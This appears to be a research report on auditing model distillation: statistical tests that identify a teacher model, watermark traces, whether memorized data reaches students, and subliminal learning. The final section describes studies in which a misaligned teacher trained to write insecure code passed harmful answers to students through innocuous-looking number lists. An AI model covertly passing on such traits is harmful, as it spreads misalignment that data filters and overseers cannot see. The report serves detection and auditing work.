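A false name is easy to remove, as the Qwen2.5 chat models show, and style also changes readily. Sun and colleagues could tell Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions apart 96.8% of the time, and their ChatGPT experiment shows that fine-tuning on a new source can remove most of the differences between two models. Rawat and colleagues leave open whether a student's style would point to the teacher or to a second model that rewrote the teacher's text before the student trained on it.

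Copied factual mistakes may last longer than copied style, because a developer can change a model's tone with a general set of conversations but has to find each error to correct it. None of these studies measured how long copied errors last. An inspector with access to intermediate checkpoints could test the earliest ones, saved before later training changed the model's style and taught it a new name.

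## Statistical tests for whether a model had a given teacher

Copied errors and stylistic habits can suggest that one model taught another, and researchers have built several statistical tests to check whether it did. In experiments with fine-tuned students, the best tests identified the right teacher from a short list almost every time. It is much less certain that these tests would work on a student that started from random weights.

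### Comparing the suspect with an earlier checkpoint

Training on a teacher's text should make a model better at predicting that teacher's text. Rawat and colleagues base their test on this. The inspector collects some public questions and has each candidate teacher answer them. For each answer, the inspector measures the average loss per token of the suspect model, $\ell_S$, and of a reference model, $\ell_R$, which is usually an earlier checkpoint from the same line. Candidate $k$'s score on question $x_i$ is

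$$f_{k,i} = \ell_R\bigl(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\bigr) - \ell_S\bigl(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's answer. A positive score means that the suspect predicts the answer better than the reference model does. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

The comparison with a reference model is necessary because some models write text that any model would find easy to predict. Here is an invented example:

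| Candidate | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A is the better guess for the teacher because the suspect improved most over the reference model on A's answers. The suspect predicts B's answers best, but so does the reference model.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers to two collections of questions, mostly about math. Each combination of model, teacher and collection produced one student, trained on about 1,000 answers. The researchers kept the 19 of these 24 students that had become better at math. The candidates were the three teachers and a Gemma model that had taught none of the students. The test questions came from the collection the student had not trained on. The table shows how often each method identified the right teacher, where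 guessing would give 25%.

| True teacher | Students | Suspect's loss alone | Suspect compared with its earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 0% | 100% |

The method still identified every teacher when the researchers replaced the math questions with programming tasks. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher to rank first.

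The test also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidate teachers for each of seven released models that had learned from its outputs, six of them trained by DeepSeek itself. But when the test used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, it did not identify R1 for any of them. This seriously limits the test for detecting closed reasoning models as teachers, because their developers show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

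The teacher's instructions also affect the test's accuracy. When the teacher had followed a highly customized prompt, the test was right for only two of four students. It was right for three after the researchers showed each candidate a few examples of the student's writing.

### When the teacher may not be on the list

Choosing the best candidate always names a teacher, even if the real one is not on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore built a stricter version that measures the gap between the top two candidates. It reports distillation only if this gap is clearly above a threshold on two sets of questions and the top candidate is the same on both.

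The stricter test detected all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, which both write out their reasoning, but only one of Llama's seven students. The researchers then took the true teacher off the list to see whether the test would flag another model instead. It flagged none when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set it without any of that teacher's students, as an inspector dealing with an unfamiliar teacher would have to, the test flagged the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases.

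Rawat and colleagues also examined three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown:

| Suspect | Reference model | Candidates at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1, QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview |

The QwQ result is the most convincing because it has a close reference model and fits the release dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba previewed QwQ in November 2024 and before it released the finished model in March 2025.

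The GPT-OSS result is much weaker. GPT-2 XL is a poor reference because it is far older and has a different design. The candidates may also have learned from one another, so R1 could rank highly because it and GPT-OSS both learned from o1. o1 itself ranked low, but OpenAI does not release its full reasoning, which lowers its score. Rawat and colleagues describe all three results as preliminary, and the unusual characters discussed earlier do not resolve the question.

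### Training shadow models for comparison

Another approach is to train examples of both kinds of model and see which kind the suspect resembles. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the starting point for every other model. Their test has four steps:

1. Have the teacher write out its reasoning for 500 questions.
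2. Fine-tune 50 shadow models on this reasoning and another 50 on the dataset's own reference answers. Each model trains on a random half of the questions.
3. For each question, measure how well every shadow model predicts the teacher's reasoning, and fit a normal curve to the results for each group.
4. Measure the suspect in the same way and work out which group it fits better.

Let $g_i$ be the average log-probability that the suspect gives to the teacher's tokens on question $i$. The evidence from that question is the log of a likelihood ratio, and the test adds up this evidence over all the questions:

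$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{\mathcal{N}(g_i;\,\mu_{\text{dist},i},\,\sigma^2_{\text{dist},i})}{\mathcal{N}(g_i;\,\mu_{\text{ind},i},\,\sigma^2_{\text{ind},i})}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{500}\lambda_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve, with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the distilled or the independent shadow models.

A single question provides little evidence. The AUC was about 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent cases caught only 9% of distilled ones. If each question gave independent evidence of this strength, combining 10 questions would raise the AUC to about 0.92, and combining 50 would raise it above 0.999. With all 500 questions, Chen and Du reached an AUC of 1.0, meaning every distilled model scored higher than every independent one.

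They then convert the suspect's total into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of independent shadow models that score at least as high}}{M+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of independent shadow models. With 50 of them, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. To reach 0.001, an auditor would need 999 independent shadow models. When suspects had trained on paraphrased versions of the teacher's reasoning, their scores fell, but the test still flagged all of them at a level of 0.05.

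The test separated the models perfectly, but the comparison was fairly easy. The independent models had trained on reference answers rather than another AI model's reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on AI reasoning in general. To single out one teacher, an auditor should also train shadow models on other teachers' reasoning.

The suspects had the same starting model and training procedure as the shadow models, which would rarely be true in a real case. Chen and Du also assume that the auditor knows some of the questions the suspect trained on, for example from the teacher's query logs.

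### Comparing outputs directly

Some tests need neither an earlier checkpoint nor shadow models. Shi and colleagues use the weights of a suspect image classifier to generate artificial pictures that it classifies with high confidence. They then run the same pictures through every candidate teacher and choose the teacher whose probabilities are closest to the suspect's.

One experiment used four classifiers of different designs, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. Each was distilled into students of all four designs, which started from random weights. With 50 artificial pictures, the test identified the right teacher 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the teachers shared the same training data, the test must have picked up other differences between them. That is encouraging for re-distillation within one company, where the candidate teachers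 may have been trained on much the same text.

Accuracy was lower (74%) on the larger ImageNet collection with three candidates. The test often failed there when a small student had a larger teacher of a different design. It also became unreliable when the student's training gave more weight to the real labels than to the teacher's probabilities. Such a student could be as close to an independently trained model of its own design as to its teacher.

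Direct comparison of text has been less successful. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on answers from one of five larger models and tried to identify which model it was. Similarity in wording barely helped, and the student's text was not reliably the easiest for its true teacher to predict.

Grammatical patterns identified the teacher more accurately. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize the five teachers by common sequences of four parts of speech, such as an article, an adjective, a noun and a verb, and then applied it to the students' text. On seven datasets, it named the correct teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Sequences of words did nearly as well, with 44% to 68%. Results like these could help an inspector decide which teachers to investigate, but they are too weak to support an accusation.

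A related test identifies which questions were in the distillation data, rather than which teacher was used. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions to 80% of a set of questions. The model was more often nearly certain of its next token when it answered questions it had trained on. A score based on the first 300 tokens of each answer separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 0.918. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen questions, the method found 47% of the seen ones. An auditor without query logs might use it to find questions for a test like Chen and Du's.

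### Marking the teacher's text

A teacher's developer can make its students easier to detect by adding a watermark to the teacher's text. This is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain a common method. A secret key and the last few tokens together assign a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 to every possible next token $v$. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

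$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. In the earlier example, the teacher gave Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.20 and Melbourne 0.10. If the key assigns them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the values are 0.37, 0.59 and nearly zero, so the software picks Sydney. Averaged over all possible keys, it would still pick Canberra 70% of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $R_v$, and anyone with the key can check for this.

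A student trained on enough watermarked text learns a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favors. *TextSeal* calls such a watermark "radioactive". *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports p-values below 10<sup>-10</sup> when 10% of a student's fine-tuning data was watermarked and the tester had open access to the student. The trace also grew stronger with training. In one experiment, the p-value fell from about 10<sup>-21</sup> after one pass through the data to 10<sup>-35</sup> after four.

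According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), detection also depends on what share of the student's training text is marked. Detection should therefore be easier if a student learned entirely from one teacher's marked text. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose tokens specifically to leave a detectable trace in a student. They report stronger detection with little loss of quality, even when they did not know the student's design.

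The test in *Watermark Basins* (2026) needs only the suspect model's answers. Its null hypothesis is that these answers contain no information about the secret key, in which case the real key should fit them no better than randomly drawn keys. Random keys can therefore provide the baseline that other methods get from reference or shadow models, which makes watermarks well suited to freshly initialized students.

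The drawback is that the teacher's developer has to cooperate. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that new Claude models would mark their text to comply with the EU AI Act, and explained that checking for the mark requires Anthropic's key. Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) reported in November that most people still could not test for the mark.

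A company that re-distills its own model controls both the watermark and the key, so an inspector could not count on either. A student trained on soft labels may carry no watermark at all, because it learns from the teacher's probabilities, and this type of watermark changes only which token the software picks from them.

### Which tests would work on a fresh student

The main language-model experiments above all fine-tuned pretrained models. For Rawat and colleagues' test, a fresh student's only earlier checkpoint is its random starting weights. A random model gives roughly equal probability to every token, so its loss is about $\ln V$ on any text, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score then becomes

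$$f_{k,i} \approx \ln V - \ell_S\bigl(x_i, y_i^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Since $\ln V$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on the suspect's loss. Ranking by that loss identified only 2 of the 19 teachers.

An older model from the same family might serve as the reference instead. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Rawat and colleagues got equally good results when they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference in place of the students' own starting model. But two Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions failed as references when GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher.

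The reference also should not have learned from the teacher, which could rule out many of a company's own models. The teacher itself would be an especially bad reference, because on average no model can predict the teacher's sampled answers better than the teacher does. The true teacher's score would therefore be zero or negative, and an unrelated candidate could easily rank higher.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test that does not need an earlier checkpoint. The test measures how much probability the candidate teacher assigns to the suspect's outputs and uses several independent models to correct for outputs that would be likely under most models. This suits a fresh student better, provided the inspector can find models that are similar to the suspect but did not learn from the same teacher.

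If an inspector can obtain the candidate's probabilities, the candidate can also provide its own baseline. The inspector would sample text from candidate $k$ and calculate

$$\ell_S\bigl(y^{(k)}\bigr) - \ell_k\bigl(y^{(k)}\bigr),$$

which is the suspect's loss on that text minus the candidate's own. On average, this gap is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities, and otherwise it is positive. In the invented example, suppose A's loss on its own text is 0.85 and B's is 0.50. The gaps are then 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B, so A is again the better match. Shi and colleagues' success with image classifiers trained from scratch suggests that this kind of comparison could work. None of the studies described here tried it on a freshly initialized language model, and an inspector would still need to know how small the gap usually is between a company's old model and an ordinary successor.

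Chen and Du's method has a different problem: it takes too much compute. The auditor must train shadow models in the same way as the suspect, which for a fresh student means repeating the whole pretraining run many times. In the earlier example, the 100-billion-parameter student took 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with a teacher and would take 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> without one. Fifty shadow models of each kind would take 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 23 times as much as the teacher's original training. Even 20 of each would take more than nine times as much as that training. An auditor could train much smaller shadow models, but would first have to show that their scores predict those of full-sized ones.

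It is also unclear how well Chen and Du's test would work without the distillation queries. Rawat and colleagues' results suggest that unseen questions can be enough, at least for fine-tuned students. Zhang and colleagues' method of finding the questions would probably be less reliable for a student trained on trillions of tokens, since each question would be a tiny part of the training data.

The grammar test takes little compute and needs no checkpoint. It might work better on a freshly initialized student, which has no patterns from earlier training. But Wadhwa and colleagues assume that the true teacher is among the candidates, and they warn that teachers trained on the same data may have similar patterns.

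### What the teacher's identity leaves unknown

If a test correctly shows that a company's new model learned from its old one, the inspector knows which model's training to investigate. The result does not show how much compute that training took or when it happened.

Other tests examine the teacher's training data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) found that a student can sometimes reveal whether a particular example was in its teacher's training set. This does not provide an estimate of the total amount of data or compute used to train the teacher.

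All the teacher-detection tests also need access to the candidate teacher or its outputs. If a developer trained a teacher in secret and released only the student, the inspector would not have that teacher as a candidate. The tests could at best find that the student matched none of the known candidates, and they should give the same result for a model that never had a teacher.

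## Whether strings the teacher memorized reach the student

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word. If a student reproduces a passage that was only in its teacher's data, an inspector learns something about that data without access to the teacher. Experiments suggest that few such passages reach a student, and that the most distinctive ones are the least likely to.

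### How researchers measure memorization

The usual measure is discoverable memorization. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and has it write the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The passage counts as memorized if the model writes exactly the 50 tokens that followed in the original. In general terms, the condition is

$$G_k(z_{1:a}) = z_{a+1:a+k},$$

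where $z$ is the passage, $a$ is the length of the opening, and $G_k$ stands for the $k$ tokens the model writes. According to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), some studies use openings of up to 500 tokens, and one uses 32 tokens for both parts.

This test misses some memorized text. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining one 0.45 and a wrong token in its place 0.50. Because the test uses the most probable token at each step, the wrong token is always chosen and the passage does not count. If the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would produce the whole passage about 27% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that longer openings reveal more memorized text, but cannot make a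 model reproduce any arbitrary passage.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that even when prompted directly, two models reproduced the next 50 tokens of their training documents in only about 2% of attempts.

### Students trained on the teacher's own data

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned large teachers on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages: a student that learned from the teacher's soft labels, and a baseline trained in the ordinary way. The table shows the share of passages each model memorized.

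| Model family | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12 billion and 1.4 billion parameters) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion and 1 billion) | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion and 1.7 billion) | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The students memorized less than the baselines but predicted new text better, so learning less overall does not explain the reduced memorization. The Pythia result also held for near matches (502 passages for the student and 1,104 for the baseline) and when the researchers doubled the length of both the opening and the continuation.

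One measure of inheritance is how many passages the student memorized out of the 1,955 that the Pythia teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. The student memorized 18 (0.9%), and a student trained on hard labels memorized 50 (2.6%).

The hard-label student was trained on all 1,955 passages. To make its training text, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with its most probable tokens, as in the memorization test. This text included the original continuation of every passage the teacher had memorized. The baseline was trained on the same passages and memorized none of them, so they are hard for a model of that size to memorize. A re-distilled student as large as its teacher might retain more of them.

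Borkar and colleagues do not show what a student learns from a teacher's outputs alone, because their students started from pretrained weights and trained on the teacher's own data. The soft-label student therefore received the teacher's predictions at exactly the points where the teacher had memorized the next word. A re-distilled student would receive those predictions only if its developer ran the teacher on the same documents.

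One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the teacher's outputs. They removed the 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorized and trained another student on the rest with the same teacher. The new student memorized only four passages, none of them among the 706. If they retested the removed passages, as the count implies, the student learned none of them from the teacher's soft labels on other text.

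They also tried distillation during pretraining. The teacher was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 116,000, and the student started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 115,000. The student trained five times on the roughly one million passages that the teacher had trained on between those steps. It memorized 0.06% of them, compared with 1.57% for the teacher and 0.27% for an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model that had trained on them once. Their counts imply that the student memorized at most 185 (1.3%) of the 14,016 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not.

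Of the paper's experiments, this one is closest to re-distillation, but the student started with weights from 115,000 steps of ordinary training, not a fresh initialization. Like the other students, it trained on the teacher's own data.

### Why these students memorized less

Borkar and colleagues explain the difference through entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

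$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

The researchers examined 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline had memorized but the student had not. They measured entropy, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The teacher and the baseline both gave the original text a high probability, but the teacher's entropy was low and the baseline's was much higher. The researchers call the baseline's behavior "forced memorization" because ordinary training rewards only the token in the text, even when a small model has not learned to predict it with confidence. The student was also uncertain, but soft labels let it spread its probability over several tokens, so it did not recite the passages.

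This cannot be the whole explanation, because the hard-label student trained with the ordinary loss and still memorized only 0.07% of the passages. Also, when a teacher is almost certain of the next token, its soft label is nearly the same as a hard one.

The temperature may explain some of the soft-label result. The researchers used a temperature of 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives the memorized token a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among 100 other tokens. At a temperature of 2, the memorized token's probability falls to about 0.50, and the other half of the target goes to tokens that are not in the passage. Raising the temperature reduced the student's memorization, which fits this explanation. A developer who leaves the temperature at 1, as Busbridge and colleagues did, might pass on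 more memorized text.

The passages that students do memorize are poor evidence of a teacher. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia student memorized, the teacher and the baseline had both memorized 676. The student's memorized passages compress well and are easy for the teacher to predict, and a classifier that used only these two properties could identify them almost perfectly.

*From Teacher to Student* (2025) describes a smaller study in which the students also trained on the same examples as the teacher. According to Borkar and colleagues, it likewise found that distillation can reduce memorization.

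### Students that never trained on the originals directly

In the translation experiments described earlier, Dankers and Raunak found that students trained on the teacher's translations of the original sentences memorized more than same-sized baselines trained on the original translations. All the models appear to have started from random weights, as is usual in translation research, so these students are more like a re-distilled model than the Pythia students were.

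The students produced exact copies of the original translations 3.4% more often than the baselines did. This is weak evidence of memorization, since many sentences have one obvious translation and the students were also better translators. The researchers therefore used a stricter measure, extractive memorization, in which a model writes the full original translation after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence. Among exact copies, the share that met this standard was 57% higher for students than for baselines. The table gives the approximate number of examples.

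| Translation | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 |
| German to English | 27,000 | 17,000 | 12,000 |
| Polish to English | 55,000 | 17,000 | 9,000 |
| English to Polish | 63,000 | 35,000 | 24,000 |
| French to German | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

Some of the original translations reached the students because the teachers reproduced 18.4% of them word for word. The students memorized more from this fraction than the baselines memorized from the full set. The teachers may have filtered the translations, passing on those that were easiest to learn. When the teacher compared several candidate translations before choosing one, the students no longer memorized more than the baselines for one of the two language pairs tested.

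The students also memorized the teachers' own wording. Given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student added a website name that had appeared in its teacher's translation of the full sentence. A string that a teacher invented could link a student to that teacher, but it would not reveal what the teacher had trained on.

Dankers and Raunak identified examples that a model is unlikely to get right unless it has trained on them, by comparing models that had trained on each example with models that had not. Even in this study, the students reproduced these distinctive examples less often than others, which is the most useful result for an inspector.

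Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, randomly divided 11,000 instructions and answers into two halves. They fine-tuned teachers on one half and used six distillation methods to train pretrained students on the other. They checked how much of the teacher's half each model could recite, up to 32 tokens per example. For 11.35% of the examples, the student recited as many tokens as the teacher.

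That figure probably overstates what the students inherited, because the researchers did not test students that had no teacher. Recitation was most common in classification and in questions about a supplied passage. The prompt largely determines the answer in these tasks, so a pretrained student could often get it right without a teacher.

Their other test has a better control, because it compares the student's loss on the teacher's examples with its loss on examples that no model had used. They divided the data at random, so a student that had inherited nothing would give an AUC of about 0.5. The highest AUC was 0.83, but the averages for the three sizes of GPT-2 student were between 0.58 and 0.61. For students from OPT, another model family, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused examples caught only about 1.8% of the teacher's examples. The students had therefore picked up some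 information about the teacher's data, but rarely enough to identify a particular example.

### How soft labels can reveal items the student never saw

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed that a student can learn facts its teacher memorized even if they are missing from the student's own training data. They gave each item in a dataset a random label, so that nobody could work out one label from the others. They trained a teacher on all the items, then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of them and tested it on the rest.

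In the simplest version, the teacher has two weights and gives an item with coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$ the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A positive score means label A and a negative one means label B. Suppose the student learns that the teacher gives item (1, 0) a score of 3 and item (0, 1) a score of −5. The weights must then be 3 and −5, so the teacher gives item (1, 1) a score of −2, which means label B. The student has recovered a memorized label for an item that was not in its training data. The labels A and B for the first two items would not have been enough to determine the label of the third.

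To recover the teacher's weights, a student needs as many independent scores as there are weights. A teacher of this kind can memorize almost two random labels per weight, so one with 1,600 weights can memorize 2,500 labels. A student given the teacher's scores for 2,000 of those items has more than enough equations to find all the weights, and from them the other 500 labels.

The researchers saw a weaker version of this effect in GPT-2. The teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students trained on soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly labeled 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest. Guessing would give 0.1%.

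It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a large language model. The GPT-2 students had the teacher's full set of probabilities, and all the items had the same form. In a smaller network, removing just the lowest of the 100 probabilities in each soft label noticeably reduced what students recovered. Developers often discard far more. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google sampled 256 token probabilities at each position from a vocabulary of about 262,000 and set the rest to zero.

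In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, higher temperatures helped student models recover unseen items, although extremely high ones would erase the information. In the Pythia result, higher temperatures reduced memorization. These results are compatible because a higher temperature gives more weight to small probabilities, which contain information about other items, and less weight to the token that continues the current passage.

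### Why the results differ

The studies gave their students different material and measured different things:

| Study | Student's training data | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | The teacher's own passages | Soft | Student memorized 18 of 1,955 passages memorized by the teacher but not the baseline |
| Borkar and colleagues | Original openings, continued by the teacher | Hard | Student memorized 50 of the same 1,955 |
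| Dankers and Raunak | Original sentences with the teacher's translations | Hard | 57% more extractive memorization than the baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | A separate half of the dataset | Soft and hard | Weak signs of the teacher's half |
| Behrens and Zdeborová | Some of the memorized items | Soft | GPT-2 students recovered 21% to 65% of unseen labels |

Hard-label students memorized less than the baseline in one of the first two studies and more in the other, so the type of label does not explain the disagreement. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A sentence has far fewer plausible translations than the opening of a web page has plausible continuations, and the translation students had every source sentence in their data. The Pythia models had also already been pretrained.

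The results also depend on which text is counted. The 1,955 passages exclude everything the baseline memorized, and therefore the text a student would most easily pick up, while the translation study includes that text. In both studies, however, the student memorized less than its teacher.

### Whether rare strings appear in the teacher's text

As with any rare behavior, a hard-label student can pick up a string from its teacher only if the teacher writes at least part of it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They created 50-word test strings, planted about half of them in collections of movie reviews and news articles, repeating each 12 times, and held back the rest for comparison. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each collection, then had each model write new reviews or articles.

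Someone with access to the model's probabilities could tell almost perfectly which unusual strings it had trained on, with an AUC above 0.99. With only text the model had written, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.65. A string had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the probabilities.

The more unusual a string was, the better the model memorized it, but the most unusual strings left almost no trace in the text it generated. A model writing an ordinary review is unlikely to produce a random sequence of words. Exact copying was rare even for less unusual strings that the researchers had repeated 16 times. On average, the generated text contained about five of a planted string's four-word sequences, compared with about four when the model had never seen the string. Eight-word sequences hardly ever appeared.

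In the movie reviews, strings that began like ordinary reviews and then became unusual were easier to detect than strings that were unusual throughout. This suggests that a rare string is more likely to reach a student if the developer's prompts happen to lead into it.

### How much a recited string proves

Suppose a private dataset contains a long serial number, and the suspect model completes it from the first few words of the document. An unrelated model would almost never guess the number, so the main alternative explanation is a public copy that nobody found. Suppose the chance of that is one in 100,000. Suppose also that a student of a teacher that had memorized the number would recite it 0.9% of the time, the soft-label rate from the Pythia experiment. The recitation is then 0.009/0.00001 = 900 times as likely if the model had such a teacher as if neither the model nor any teacher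 had trained on the dataset.

If the model does not recite the number, the likelihood ratio is about 0.99, so the odds of such a teacher barely change. Even failures on 100 such strings, if independent, would lower those odds only to about 40% of their original value. The true rate for a rare serial number is probably below 0.9%, which would make these failures even less informative.

An inspector cannot tell from a recited string alone whether the student learned it from a teacher or from the original document. The inspector would have to search the student's training data for the string, including text that the developer had other models write. If the records are complete and the string is missing from both that data and every public source, a teacher is the most likely explanation. If the developer re-distilled its model on the old training documents, the string will be in the student's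 data anyway. In either case, if the developer did not declare the dataset, its account of the training data is incomplete.

A passage that many models could produce is much weaker evidence that one model taught another, because models of the same family often memorize the same easy passages from shared data. In the web-text experiments, the Pythia teacher had memorized 80% of the passages that the Pythia baseline had. But the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models had no memorized passages in common, even though Borkar and colleagues trained them on the same data. So if a suspect model reproduces the same passages as a candidate teacher from another family, shared training data is a less convincing explanation, and the tests for identifying a teacher would be worth running.

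Looser matching finds more memorized material, but each match is weaker evidence of memorization. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) estimates that approximate string matching misses at least nine tenths of the post-training data that can be extracted from models, and recommends comparing meaning instead. However, a match in meaning is less convincing than a matching serial number, because an independent model could write an answer with the same meaning but could not guess the number.

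A model may also fail to recite a string for reasons unrelated to distillation. Google, for example, filtered Gemma 3's pretraining data to remove some personal information and reduce the risk of recitation. Finding no memorized strings in a model is therefore very weak evidence that it had a teacher.

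## Whether a teacher's traits pass through data that does not show them

Subliminal learning occurs when a student picks up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. The effect can be strong when the student and teacher began as the same model, but it is usually weak when they began as different models. None of the studies described here tested it on a language model that started from random weights, so a hidden trait is an unreliable clue to a re-distilled model's teacher.

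### Visible and hidden traits

Most traits are visible in what the teacher writes. If a teacher flatters its users, its answers contain flattery, and a student can learn flattery from those answers whatever weights it started from. The same is true of copied errors and stock phrases.

Cloud and colleagues count a trait as hidden only if the training text neither mentions it nor contains anything associated with it. A preference for France might not count as hidden if the text included the number 33, which is France's international phone code. Soft labels complicate the distinction because the teacher can give "owl" an unusually high probability even in a passage that never mentions owls.

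### The number experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls.
2. Have it continue 30,000 lists of numbers, and discard any answers in the wrong format.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
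4. Ask this student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction produced no comparable change. The lists contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, which left little room for hints about owls. The preference did not appear when the researchers put the same lists in the model's prompt instead of training it on them.

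In a second experiment, the researchers tested a more serious trait by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They had it write number lists and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, while students of two harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The rate was about 8% for a student trained on the harmful teacher's solutions to math problems, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that looked harmless.

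Cloud and colleagues then paired teachers and students from four OpenAI models, and in a separate test paired GPT-4.1 nano with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences passed reliably only between copies of the same model, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also passed them to each other. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that these two share an initialization. If the numbers had contained ordinary clues about owls, the other models should have been able to learn from them too.

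*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit with a skill, counting the letters in a word. Its teacher was 97.6% accurate. Training another copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions made that copy better at counting letters, though still far worse than the teacher. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after such training, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

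### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step that gives it a trait, and the student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The student's step also moves it toward the trait, except in the rare case where the two steps are exactly at right angles.

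The reason is easiest to see for a model with a single output $f$ and squared error as the loss. Let the teacher's new weights be $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The student's step on input $x$ is then in the direction

$$\Delta_S = 2\,[f(x;\theta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)]\,\nabla f(x) \approx 2\varepsilon\,[\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T]\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output. Multiplying by the teacher's direction gives

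$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx 2\varepsilon\,[\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta_T]^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

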